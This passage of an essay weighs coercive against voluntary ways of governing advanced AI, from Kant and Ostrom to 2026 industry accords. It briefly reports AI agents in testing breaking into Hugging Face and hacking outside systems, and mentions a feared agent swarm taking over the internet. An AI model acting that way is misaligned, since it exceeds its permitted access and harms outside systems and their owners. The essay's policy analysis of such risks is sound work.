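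Suppose the United States offered to sell China its best chips in return for limits on AI training. China would be better off than under the present export controls. But if China has a right to buy chips freely, the United States is threatening to keep withholding something it owes. The philosopher David Zimmerman argued that an offer can coerce if the person making it has kept the other from getting something better. That could apply here, because the United States has pressed other countries not to supply China. The two governments could therefore honestly disagree about whether the offer was coercive.

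In *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, Anderson (2010) argues that philosophers have paid too much attention to pressure on the victim's will and too little to power. On his view, a coercer uses a large advantage in power to limit what someone else can do, as police do when they arrest a suspect. Matching threats between the United States and China might then not be coercion, because neither can easily overpower the other, while the same threat against Malaysia probably would be.

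Some philosophers call a threat coercive only if it is wrong to make it. Others also count justified threats as coercive, such as when a police officer orders a gunman to drop his weapon. The second usage leaves open whether coercion over AI could be justified, instead of ruling it out by definition.

### People who never consented

One objection to coercion is that no one has the right to force rules on people who never agreed to them. Nearly four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China. If those two countries wrote an AI agreement and made everyone else obey it, most of humanity would have had no say in it.

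Kant made the classic version of this argument in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), where he proposed a federation of free states that would prevent war without ruling its members. He thought that people living without any government have a right to force each other to form one, but that states have no such right over other states, because each already has its own legal order. He also denied that one state could wage war to punish another, since neither is the other's superior.

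Kleingeld argues in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* that Kant kept a world federation with enforceable laws as an ideal, provided that states joined it willingly. Many readers think he rejected world government altogether, but on Kleingeld's reading he rejected only a world monarchy, in which one state absorbs the rest and rules as a despot. If stronger states forced a country to join the federation, they would override its citizens' right to make their own laws. This applies even to a dictatorship, because people who want to be rid of a dictator may not want foreigners to choose what comes next.

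Kleingeld also criticises the philosopher Thomas Carson's proposal that the great powers agree on a world state and then compel the other countries to join. An AI ban that let its members attack projects in countries that had never signed would be open to much the same criticism.

Friedrich Gentz, a writer and diplomat, objected in 1800 that a voluntary treaty lasts only until some member has both the will and the power to break it, and that peace would have lasted that long without the treaty. Downs and colleagues made a similar point two centuries later about promises that are easy to keep. Kleingeld answers that a league gives states a standing place to settle disputes, so critics should also count the wars it prevents, delays or shortens. A voluntary AI body could likewise clear up a false alarm about a rival's data centre, though it could not stop a government determined to race.

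The main reply to the argument from consent is that racing also affects people who never agreed to it. If an American project had a 1% chance of killing everyone, about 96% of the people it endangered would live outside the United States. Kant himself wrote in a footnote that a lawless neighbour injures me merely by being a constant threat, so I may make him either accept common laws with me or move away. He didn't extend this right to states, because they already have laws at home. But a country's laws may do little to protect foreigners from its AI, and nobody can move out of the AI's range.

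This reply is persuasive when the risk is large, but it doesn't show who may use force. Almost everything people do, including flying aircraft over houses, puts strangers at some risk, so only a serious risk can justify stopping someone. Governments disagree about how serious the risk from AI is. A state that bombs a data centre based on its own estimate also endangers people who never consented. The reply is therefore a better argument for compulsory rules that the endangered countries help to write than for action by whichever country is strongest.

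### Powers that might become permanent

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, published in 2019, is a well-known argument for stronger policing and global governance. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that, by default, devastates the civilization that invents it. "By default" means in a world like ours, where governments can't reliably stop every dangerous individual or settle their worst disputes with each other, and people have many different motives.

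If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and one person in a million wanted to destroy a city and didn't fear punishment, police would have to catch about 8,000 people worldwide before any of them acted. Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts an officer to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of the world's output.

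Other black balls would tempt governments rather than individuals, for example by giving an advantage to whichever state struck first. Watching citizens would not help much with these. States would need a global authority strong enough to restrain them all. An AI race between great powers looks more like this second problem, at least while the most dangerous systems need large data centres.

Bostrom argues that these powers would be necessary if the urn contains a black ball and invention continues. He treats this as one reason to build them and leaves open whether the reasons against are stronger. One danger he mentions is that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live.

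The economist Bryan Caplan thinks this danger is the greater one. In a post on Econlib (2005), he asked why totalitarian governments, which try to control every part of life, had not lasted longer. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and China became less repressive after Mao. To last, such a government needs successors who still believe in it. It could shield them from foreign ideas, but then it would fall behind freer rivals. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals, so it could keep its future leaders isolated and might last indefinitely.

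On Econlib (2008), Caplan recalled giving a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. In the book chapter that post describes, he lowered the estimate to 0.1% if the number of countries doesn't fall and raised it to 25% if only one is left. He admits these are guesses and warns that exaggerated fears of doom could become the excuse for creating a world government. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* adds that people harmed by a world government could not escape by moving to another country.

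Supporters of enforcement can reply that an agency that counts chips is far from a world government. It would have no army and collect no taxes, and the United States or China could stop cooperating with it. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the problem, points out that a totalitarian regime would have to dominate much of the world and then entrench itself, both of which are difficult. However, an actual world government would already have taken the first step. An AI treaty could also strengthen tyranny within countries by giving a dictator a respectable reason to spy on scientists.

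Leaving AI unregulated also risks tyranny, because the winner of an AI race might use superintelligence to rule everyone else. Caplan's argument therefore counts against an AI treaty only if the treaty would make lasting tyranny more likely than a race would. That seems doubtful for a treaty limited to large data centres, but much more plausible for one that required governments to watch individuals.

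A treaty of the first kind might slowly turn into the second, because better training methods keep reducing the computation needed. At the rate Scher and colleagues estimate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁰ in ten years. One H100 chip could do that in five days. The trend may well slow, especially if governments restrict research, but governments may still have to monitor more people the longer a ban lasts.

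The historical evidence on whether coercive powers end is mixed. For more than forty years, American presidents have renewed the national emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. But the UN Security Council closed its weapons inspection body for Iraq in 2007, once it had nothing left to inspect. An international agency whose members must regularly vote to renew it is probably easier to end than a police power that one government controls.

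### Mistakes that an enforcer can't correct

An enforcer might also ban the wrong thing. Caplan writes that few problems turned out to be as "intolerable" as people thought at the time. Overpopulation is a good example. In the mid-1970s the Indian government suspended many civil rights, and officials sterilised more than six million men in a single year, many of them under pressure. China introduced its one-child policy in 1980, although its birth rate had already fallen sharply.

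Indian voters removed their government in 1977, and the mass sterilisations ended. China kept its one-child policy until the end of 2015. In both cases, people could see that birth rates were also falling in countries that did not use force. If a single authority had imposed the same policy worldwide, nobody could have made this comparison. A worldwide limit on AI training would create the same problem, because no country could train beyond the limit and show that doing so was safe.

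Experts can also underestimate a danger. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not react. Fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Unlike this accident, one that killed everyone would leave no scientists to learn from it.

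Supporters of a ban therefore argue that an unnecessary ban would do less harm than failing to impose a necessary one. Suppose a ban delays medical advances by five years, and one million people die for each year of delay. Even if we count only people alive today, the ban would save more lives in expectation than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points. Someone who thinks the danger is real but small could therefore accept a ban.

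The calculation assumes that the ban works and that governments can lift it later. If the ban only moves research into secret laboratories, people lose the medical advances and get no safety in return. If nobody can lift it, the losses continue forever.

Negotiators could reduce the second problem by making each limit expire after, say, two years unless members renewed it. But if renewal had to be unanimous, one government that wanted to race could end the limit by refusing. If the limit instead stayed until everyone agreed to lift it, one government could keep a mistaken limit in place. Requiring a large majority would be a compromise, although the United States and China would probably both insist on a veto.

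### Secrecy and lost trust

Threats and attacks may also push dangerous work out of sight, as happened in Iraq and Iran. Threats against individuals can have a similar effect, because an engineer who could go to prison for a forbidden experiment has good reason to hide an accident that happened during it. American aviation regulators encourage pilots to report their own unintentional mistakes by waiving some penalties for those who do so promptly.

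Kant thought that even in war, states should not use assassination, poisoning, spies or incitement to treason, because enemies who use them can no longer trust each other enough to make peace. He also predicted that such methods would continue in peacetime. Secretly corrupting a rival's training run in peacetime seems to belong on the same list. But verification relies partly on spies and informers, so a government that followed Kant strictly would find it harder to detect cheating.

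States also notice what happens to others that give in to pressure. Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003, after years of sanctions and months of secret talks. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea's government said Libya had been tricked into disarming so that it would be easier to attack. The pressure on Libya may have worked, but the intervention made it harder to persuade other states to disarm.

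On the other hand, penalties can create trust by giving each side a reason to expect the other to comply. We can compare the two effects using the assurance game. With a 20% risk of catastrophe, each state held back if it was at least 44% confident that its rival would too. If a state that races also expects to lose 0.2 in penalties, it needs only 33% confidence, since (0.8 − 0.2)/1.8 = 0.33. If its confidence was 40% before the threat of penalties, the threat makes it hold back as long as its confidence stays above 33%, but not if the threat seems so hostile that confidence drops to 30%.

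Penalties are less likely to look hostile if they apply equally to both sides and both accepted them in advance. This is a reason to write them into an agreement rather than announce them during a crisis.

### The American objection

The United States instead bases its argument on sovereignty, a state's right to govern itself. In September 2026 it agreed to regular talks with China on AI. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, then wrote that the talks must not drift towards global governance. He rejected any attempt to build "a globalist scheme of control", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The United States has also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI.

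Trump repeated the objection to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November. He opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him calling the technology "almost completely good" but saying that its bad elements needed careful management.

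The best argument against coercive methods is that no electorate could replace the head of a world AI agency, whereas American voters can replace a president who regulates AI badly. The Cato Institute argues that voters already know too little about national politics and would know even less about the politics of a world government. However, an American president's decisions about AI also affect billions of foreigners who can't vote in American elections.

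The American objection is not to coercion itself, since the June order to Anthropic and the November chip rule both used American power over people and companies in other countries. At home, Trump has appointed four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", which has no authority from Congress, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). In a November commentary, *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?*, Cash (2026) asks why Trump seems to believe that he alone should govern AI.

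The administration's view is consistent if it means that the United States may coerce other countries but is exempt from coercion itself. Few other governments would accept that as a principle. If it means that every country should govern its own AI, other countries could fairly object to the American measures that reach into their territory.

Sovereignty doesn't rule out a binding treaty either. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held in 1923 that the right to make international commitments is part of a state's sovereignty. A treaty that the United States chose to sign and applied through its own laws would not subject Americans to a foreign government, though it would leave later presidents with fewer choices.

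### Whether communities could restrain AI themselves

Some campaigners distrust both world government and their own governments. They think groups around the world could govern themselves well enough to keep dangerous AI from being built, without mass surveillance. They argue that people underestimate this option because they compare it with an imaginary AI that will solve everything. In their view, humans have similar bodies and needs and a long shared history, so they should find it easier to coordinate with each other than to permanently control machines that share none of these.

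Communities have some power over AI companies, which need land, electricity, water and skilled staff. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data centre project after residents objected to the water and power it would use. The developer then pursued the project outside the city's limits. Local resistance can delay a project and make it more expensive, but it often sends the project somewhere else. Resistance is also much harder where a government jails protesters.

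The usual objection is that one group that goes ahead can undo everyone else's restraint. The campaigners reply that anyone who doubts people can restrain a few reckless companies should doubt even more that they can restrain a superintelligence. That is a good reason not to build one, but it doesn't show how to stop the companies. The Tucson council also used government power when it voted. Communities can avoid a world government this way, but they still need someone with the authority to refuse.

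### Four ways to reject coercion

People who say they reject coercion may mean at least four things, which rule out very different methods.

| What someone rejects | What this rules out | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | Bombing and destructive sabotage | Sanctions, loss of chip supplies, fines and licences |
| Force and threats between states | Attacks, and sanctions meant to make a country obey | Treaties, agreed inspections, rewards and national laws |
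| A central enforcer | World government and international police | Any enforcement by individual states, even bombing |
| All compulsion by states | Licences, fines, court orders and prison | Persuasion, boycotts and voluntary standards |

Rejecting violence is compatible with binding rules, as the Montreal Protocol's trade measures show. Domestic fines, however, work partly because officers can seize the property of a company that won't pay, and they may use force if someone resists. Someone who rejects even that use of force has to give up compulsory domestic law too. Most people who reject violence probably mean that governments shouldn't bomb or sabotage each other.

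Rejecting threats between states is also compatible with a binding treaty, but how far depends on the baseline for what counts as a threat. A state's warning that it will stop complying if the other side does is a threat if the baseline is both sides complying, but not if the baseline is having no treaty. Without at least this warning, a treaty could survive in an assurance game, where each side prefers to comply as long as the other does, but would probably fail in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by defecting whatever the other does.

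Rejecting a central enforcer still leaves room for the most violent methods. The proposed ban on superintelligence lets each member attack on its own judgement, and mutual sabotage needs no treaty. Both avoid a world government, so they could be acceptable to someone who fears global tyranny, though not to someone who fears war.

If states rejected all compulsion, they could not impose binding rules on companies. A government could still sign a treaty, but it could not force a developer to follow it. AI companies also depend on compulsion more than they may notice. They can keep their model weights private partly because the police and courts punish theft. If states stopped enforcing laws against theft too, dangerous models would spread more easily.

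Someone could reject violence between states, threats of sanctions and a central enforcer and still support binding rules. Governments would agree on the rules, consent to inspections and apply the rules to companies through their own courts. That would deal with a reckless company whose government wanted to stop it. If a government started a forbidden project, the others could only publish the evidence, try to persuade it to stop, or end their own compliance.

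## Ways to coordinate without coercion

Without using threats, governments and companies can still change what their rivals know, expect and stand to lose. They can agree on common standards, share information about risks, be open about their own work, make pledges that depend on what others do, or build defences.

### Standards, warnings and openness

Some standards need no enforcement because companies benefit from following them. Once most ports handle one size of shipping container, for example, a company that uses another size only hurts itself. People who test AI have a similar reason to agree on methods, since a British institute and a Japanese one can't compare their measurements of a model's hacking skill if they use different tasks. The head of the UN's telecommunications agency argues that standards can turn broad promises about AI safety into practical requirements, as Stokel-Walker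 reports. But it is harder for a shared standard to get companies to test at all than to get them to use the same methods, because a company that skips the tests gains time on its rivals and its product still works.

Sharing information about incidents can change how dangerous a government thinks AI is. A well-documented accident might raise its estimate of the risk above 13%, the level at which a state in the two-state game would hold back if it trusted its partner. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's direct competitor Anthropic, names this incident in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) as one of two reasons he now wants AI development to slow down.

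However, companies have reasons not to report accidents. A company that reports its accidents looks more dangerous than one that hides them, and a detailed account of how a model escaped could help someone repeat it. The same evidence can also make one official want to restrict a model and another want to use it, because a model that breaks into networks by accident might be very useful to an army.

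With mutual transparency, each side tells the other what it is doing. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching long-range ballistic missiles, so that neither mistakes a test for an attack. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would keep giving notice. Governments could give similar notice of large AI training runs. In the assurance game with a 20% risk of catastrophe, a state needs to be 44% confident that its rival will hold back before it will do the same. Notices that raised its confidence from 40% to 50% would therefore persuade it to hold back.

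Under voluntary openness, a government can still announce its civilian projects and hide a military one. Openness also depends on leaders continuing to care about it. The G7's Hiroshima reporting framework is a questionnaire in which AI companies describe how they manage risks. Officials updated it in May 2026, but the G7 leaders' texts then did not mention it, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

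### Pledges that wait for others

A conditional pledge takes effect only once enough others have made it. In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, each state gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 5. Suppose each state is offered a pledge to hold back if the other signs too. Either can sign without risking anything, because if the other refuses, the pledge lapses and both race, so the signer gets 1, just as it would have anyway. If both sign, both get 3. A state can't get 5 by refusing, because its refusal leaves the other free to race.

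A conditional pledge removes the fear of going first but not the temptation to cheat in secret, so it might be enough in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

In larger groups, a state may also refuse to sign because it expects the others to cooperate without it. In Barrett's example with five states, each state that cooperates loses 4 and gives every state, including itself, 3. If a pledge takes effect only when all five sign, each gets 11 if they do and nothing if one refuses, so all five should sign. But if the fifth state expects the others to go ahead without it, it refuses, because it would get 12 instead of 11, while the others would get 8 each. The condition works only if the other four would give up that 8 each to keep their word.

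Negotiators also have to choose well the condition for a treaty to take effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only after 44 named states have ratified it. Thirty years later it is still not in force, because the United States, China and several others have not ratified it. Yet from 1999 to 2025 only North Korea is known to have tested a nuclear bomb. Most nuclear powers kept to voluntary moratoriums, partly because computer simulations reduced their need for tests and a worldwide network of sensors would probably have detected any test.

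### Defences that make racing less frightening

Another approach is to speed up technologies that protect against harm. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed this in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) and called it defensive acceleration, or d/acc. His examples include better air filtering and faster vaccines against pandemics, software that is much harder to hack, and tools that help people judge whether information is true. A country can build these without waiting for an agreement, and they reduce damage no matter who causes it.

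How this affects a race depends on which damage the defences reduce. In the earlier game, a catastrophe had probability p and gave every state a payoff of −10. If defences raise that payoff to −2, racing against a restrained rival has an expected payoff of 5(1 − p) − 2p, or 5 − 7p. Racing then beats holding back until p reaches 29%, instead of 13%. These defences make each catastrophe less harmful, but they also make states willing to accept a higher risk of one.

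The result is better if the defences protect a state that holds back while its rival races. Suppose hardened power grids and armed forces raise that state's payoff from 0 to 2 when no catastrophe occurs. At a 20% risk, holding back against a racing rival is worth 2 × 0.8 − 10 × 0.2 = −0.4, while racing as well is worth −1.2. Holding back was already the better choice against a restrained rival, so each state now holds back whatever it expects the other to do. The states need no promises or inspections, although real governments would have to believe that their defences worked.

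That belief may be hard to justify for AI. A program that finds software flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker, and nobody knows how to defend against an AI that is much more capable than its opponents. Buterin accepts that defence may not be enough, so his plan for voluntary defence includes compulsory measures as a fallback. *d/acc: one year later* (2025) suggests making people legally liable for harm from AI and, if that fails, equipping chips in large data centres so that they run only with weekly approval from three international bodies. Withholding approval could cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two.

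### Ostrom's experiment with talk and fines

Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner tested this claim in *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992).

The players were students in groups of eight. In the main version, each student received 25 tokens a round and divided them between a safe investment, which paid 5 cents a token, and a shared resource. If the group put in X tokens, the shared resource returned 23X − 0.25X² cents in total, which the players split in proportion to what each had put in.

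Compared with the safe investment, the shared resource therefore gave the group an extra 18X − 0.25X² cents. This gain is highest, at 324 cents, when the group puts in 36 tokens. But each added token lowers the return on everybody's tokens, and the player who adds it bears only part of that loss. Players who care only about their own earnings put in 8 tokens each, or 64 in total, and the gain falls to 128 cents, about 40% of the maximum.

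Some groups could talk, but any promises they made were not binding. In others, a player could pay a small fee to fine another player a larger sum.

| What the group could do | Share of the maximum gain | After subtracting fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | 73% |
| Fine, but not talk | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, with fines supplied by the experimenters | 85% | 67% |
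| Talk once, then choose to have fines | 93% | 90% |
| Talk once, then choose not to have fines | 56% | 56% |

Repeated talk more than tripled these students' gains without any penalty, contrary to Hobbes's view that agreements need enforcement. Fines without talk left them worse off than having neither, because the fines cost more than they gained. Players mostly fined people who had taken too much, but some fines were mistakes or revenge.

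The groups that discussed the problem and then adopted their own fines did best. They broke their agreements in 4% of decisions, against 42% in the groups that rejected fines. However, only six groups had this choice, and four chose fines. Those four may have been more cooperative to begin with. Researchers face the same difficulty when they compare states that sign treaties with states that don't.

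The stakes also mattered. In another version, each player had only ten tokens, so one player's cheating could do less damage, and groups achieved almost all of the possible gain through repeated talk alone.

### What long-lasting communities do

Ostrom had already studied real fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems, some of them centuries old. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she identified eight features that the lasting ones shared:

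- It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions.
- Most users can help change the rules.
- Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and grow with the seriousness of the offence.
- Users have a quick and cheap way to settle disputes.
- Outside governments accept the users' right to organise.
- Large systems have several layers, with small groups inside bigger ones.

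In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule barred anyone from sending more cows to the shared summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. A local official fined people who broke the rule and kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to look for violations. A review of 91 studies by Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás (2010) found good support for Elinor Ostrom's eight principles for managing shared resources.

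Ostrom found that communities can often cooperate without an outside enforcer, though people often cite her work as proof that they can cooperate without coercion. Her eight principles include monitoring and graduated sanctions, and the villagers of Törbel fined people who broke the rules. Her work therefore supports rejecting a world government but not rejecting all penalties.

### From villages to rival states

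In one way, an AI agreement looks easier than Ostrom's cases. The most important parties are the United States and China, which is fewer parties than there were students in each of her groups. Their officials can meet as often as they like and design their own rules. In her experiment, fines without discussion nearly eliminated the gains, which suggests that the two countries should talk before they start punishing each other.

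Other differences are less encouraging. The students learned after every round how much the group had put into the shared resource, whereas a government may not find out about a secret data centre for years. Villagers live beside each other and expect their children to do the same. Most of Ostrom's communities were also within a state that stopped disputes from turning into wars.

Graduated sanctions are a particularly poor fit for a secret superintelligence project, where the first offence could decide the contest or end in disaster. A small first penalty makes much more sense for a minor offence, such as grazing one extra cow on a shared pasture. Walker and Gardner ran a related experiment, also published in 1992, in which overuse could destroy the shared resource for good. The players could not talk, and their groups usually destroyed it, often quickly.

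Ostrom was cautious about applying her findings on local problems to global ones. In *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), she and four colleagues warned that global agreements involve far more people, usually need every government's consent, and must keep up with faster change. A village that chooses bad rules can copy its neighbour, but they pointed out that humanity has only one globe to experiment with.

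So her findings apply best when breaches are small, visible and reversible, such as late incident reports or poor records of chips. They are much less reassuring about a hidden race to build the most capable system.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

AI companies have already tried voluntary restraint. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with the models' abilities. The promise bound only Anthropic, and no outsider could penalise the company for breaking it.

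In February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment, arguing that the world might end up less safe if a careful company stopped while less careful ones continued. In its new policy, it promised regular public reports on risk and kept a narrower commitment to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Game theory predicts this outcome for a state that holds back while its rival races. Anthropic's first promise was unilateral. It applied whatever its rivals did, so it became harder to keep as they caught up. A conditional pledge that took effect only when the other leading companies signed might have lasted longer, though it might also never have taken effect.

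### The call to pace the frontier

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for companies to slow down together. He wrote that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that a swarm of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

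Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, taking seriously how hard it would be to verify. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

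Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, replied that he agreed and that his company would also admit evaluators (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right" (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the idea, but Stokel-Walker notes that none of the three helped work out the details. Trump rejected pacing because he thought it would help China, and called the premise a "sick conspiracy".

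The companies have carried out part of the first step. In October Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other assessors, which may publish independently but can face redactions and requests for delay. If an evaluator finds that a company has broken a commitment, the main consequence is bad publicity.

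The second step is harder because competitors who agree to limit or slow production may break antitrust law, which is meant to stop companies from colluding against their customers. Amodei says that some forms of coordination will need government support for this reason. Companies that all want to slow down may therefore need the government's permission, even if they don't need to be forced.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that competition is making AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed a shared slowdown. A slowdown that all companies share tends to preserve the leader's position, and Amodei presents it as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a reason for someone outside the industry to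 set the pace, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

### The White House Accord

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which includes xAI. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg drafted the text, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The heads of Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to it, but their companies did not sign. No Chinese developer took part.

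*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the companies promised. The companies would monitor their models' capabilities and whether the models behave as intended, both during training and after release. An internal team and then an outside auditor would check that the monitoring worked. Independent board members would receive the reports and make sure problems were fixed.

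The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for the controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. By then they will also "aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

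The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", carries no penalty for breaking it. But the companies made these promises to a government that had forced Anthropic to switch off two models in June, and they may suspect that ignoring the accord would bring them a similar order. If so, the accord's strength comes partly from coercion that its text doesn't mention.

### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a wider agreement on 9 November, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Developers that sign it promise to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to build ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. The second promise goes beyond many national AI laws by covering internal use. Governments promise whistleblowers a safe way to report dangers. All signatories promise to share warnings about serious incidents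 and to work towards common methods of evaluation.

The next day, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that six countries and ten companies had signed. The Dutch government's copy of the text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine countries, including Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone, and nine companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion.

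Signatories could keep many of the promises while doing little. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories merely recognise the value of exploring whether a mechanism for sharing incidents would help. The text has no common limit on risk, no deadlines and no penalties of its own, but it commits the signatories to follow safety standards set by national authorities, so any real consequence for a breach would come from national law. The French safety group CeSIA said the agreement lacked teeth. The agreement is less than a month old, so it is too early to know whether the signatories will build the shared collection of test results they promised.

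### Companies that write their own rules

The main criticism of all these promises is that companies choose what they will be judged on. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the White House Accord lets developers define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Under the December timetable, each company writes its own minimum standards and hires its own auditor. An auditor who depends on a client for future fees has a reason to be lenient. For example, auditors approved the energy company Enron's accounts for years before it collapsed in 2001.

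An internal safety team can also find a problem and be ignored. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, recounts a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the accord, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Anthony Aguirre leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous technologies. In *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), he concludes that such companies cannot be trusted to regulate themselves. He wants licences before development and before release, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and the exclusion of unsafe companies from national markets.

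Companies' record on past promises gives the critics some support. Wang and colleagues (2025) used companies' own disclosures to score 16 AI companies on their voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. The companies averaged just over half of the available points, and only 17% on protecting model weights from theft. They may have done more than they disclosed, but outsiders can't rely on promises if they can't see whether companies are keeping them.

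After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies created a code of conduct called Responsible Care, which at first had no outside inspections or penalties. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside the programme. Membership may have improved some companies' reputations without changing much of what they did.

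Defenders of voluntary steps reply that such steps create practices that later law can adopt. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and its text says that it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law. In 1974, for example, a group of leading biologists asked colleagues everywhere to pause certain experiments that combined genes from different species. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions, and the next year the US government made these conditions for research funding. But the biologists gave up little money by waiting, and most of them depended on a few public funders who could enforce the rules later.

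AI has gone through a similar change. Anthropic and a few other companies began publishing plans for managing severe risks in 2023, and 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to do the same. California's SB 53 then made such plans compulsory for the largest developers. Legislators could require the plans partly because companies had shown that they were feasible. The law has the same weakness as the voluntary commitments, since each developer still writes its own plan and can change it.

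Voluntary steps can also make a law less likely. Basu says the accord made self-regulation Washington's official response to a run of AI safety failures, and a company that already has an auditor can argue that it doesn't need a regulator. One way to avoid this may be to back up the voluntary body with a government regulator, as in the American nuclear industry. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, power companies set up a private institute to inspect each other's plants, because they knew another accident anywhere could ruin them all. A company that ignored the institute still faced a government regulator that could close its reactors. In 1987 the regulator closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding operators asleep at work. The institute then pressed the plant's owner to replace its top managers, and they left.

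## What a minimal set of shared rules would contain

Companies are limited in what they can promise on their own, so many people want governments to agree on at least a minimal set of rules. The rules can be minimal in number, in how much they demand, or in how far they intrude on a country's domestic affairs.

A treaty can be minimal in one of these ways but not the others. A single rule against training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations would fit on one page, but it would require a great deal of its parties and bring inspectors into data centres. The Paris Call contains many promises, but they require little of its supporters and are even less intrusive.

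The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 had five articles and stopped the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain from testing nuclear weapons in the air, under water or in space. It needed no inspectors, because each side could detect such tests from abroad. The negotiators left out underground tests, largely because the Americans and Soviets could not agree on how many inspections a ban on them would require. Few dangerous AI activities are as visible from abroad as a nuclear explosion in the air, so a government that wants to keep inspectors out will usually have to accept either weaker rules or strong ones it cannot check.

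### Six candidates

The ratings below are rough, and better drafting could improve several of them.

| Rule | Clarity | Ease of checking | Shared interest | Risk it could reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn each other about serious AI incidents | Low until the parties define an incident | Medium, since victims may reveal what a government hides | High | Retaliation for a misunderstood accident |
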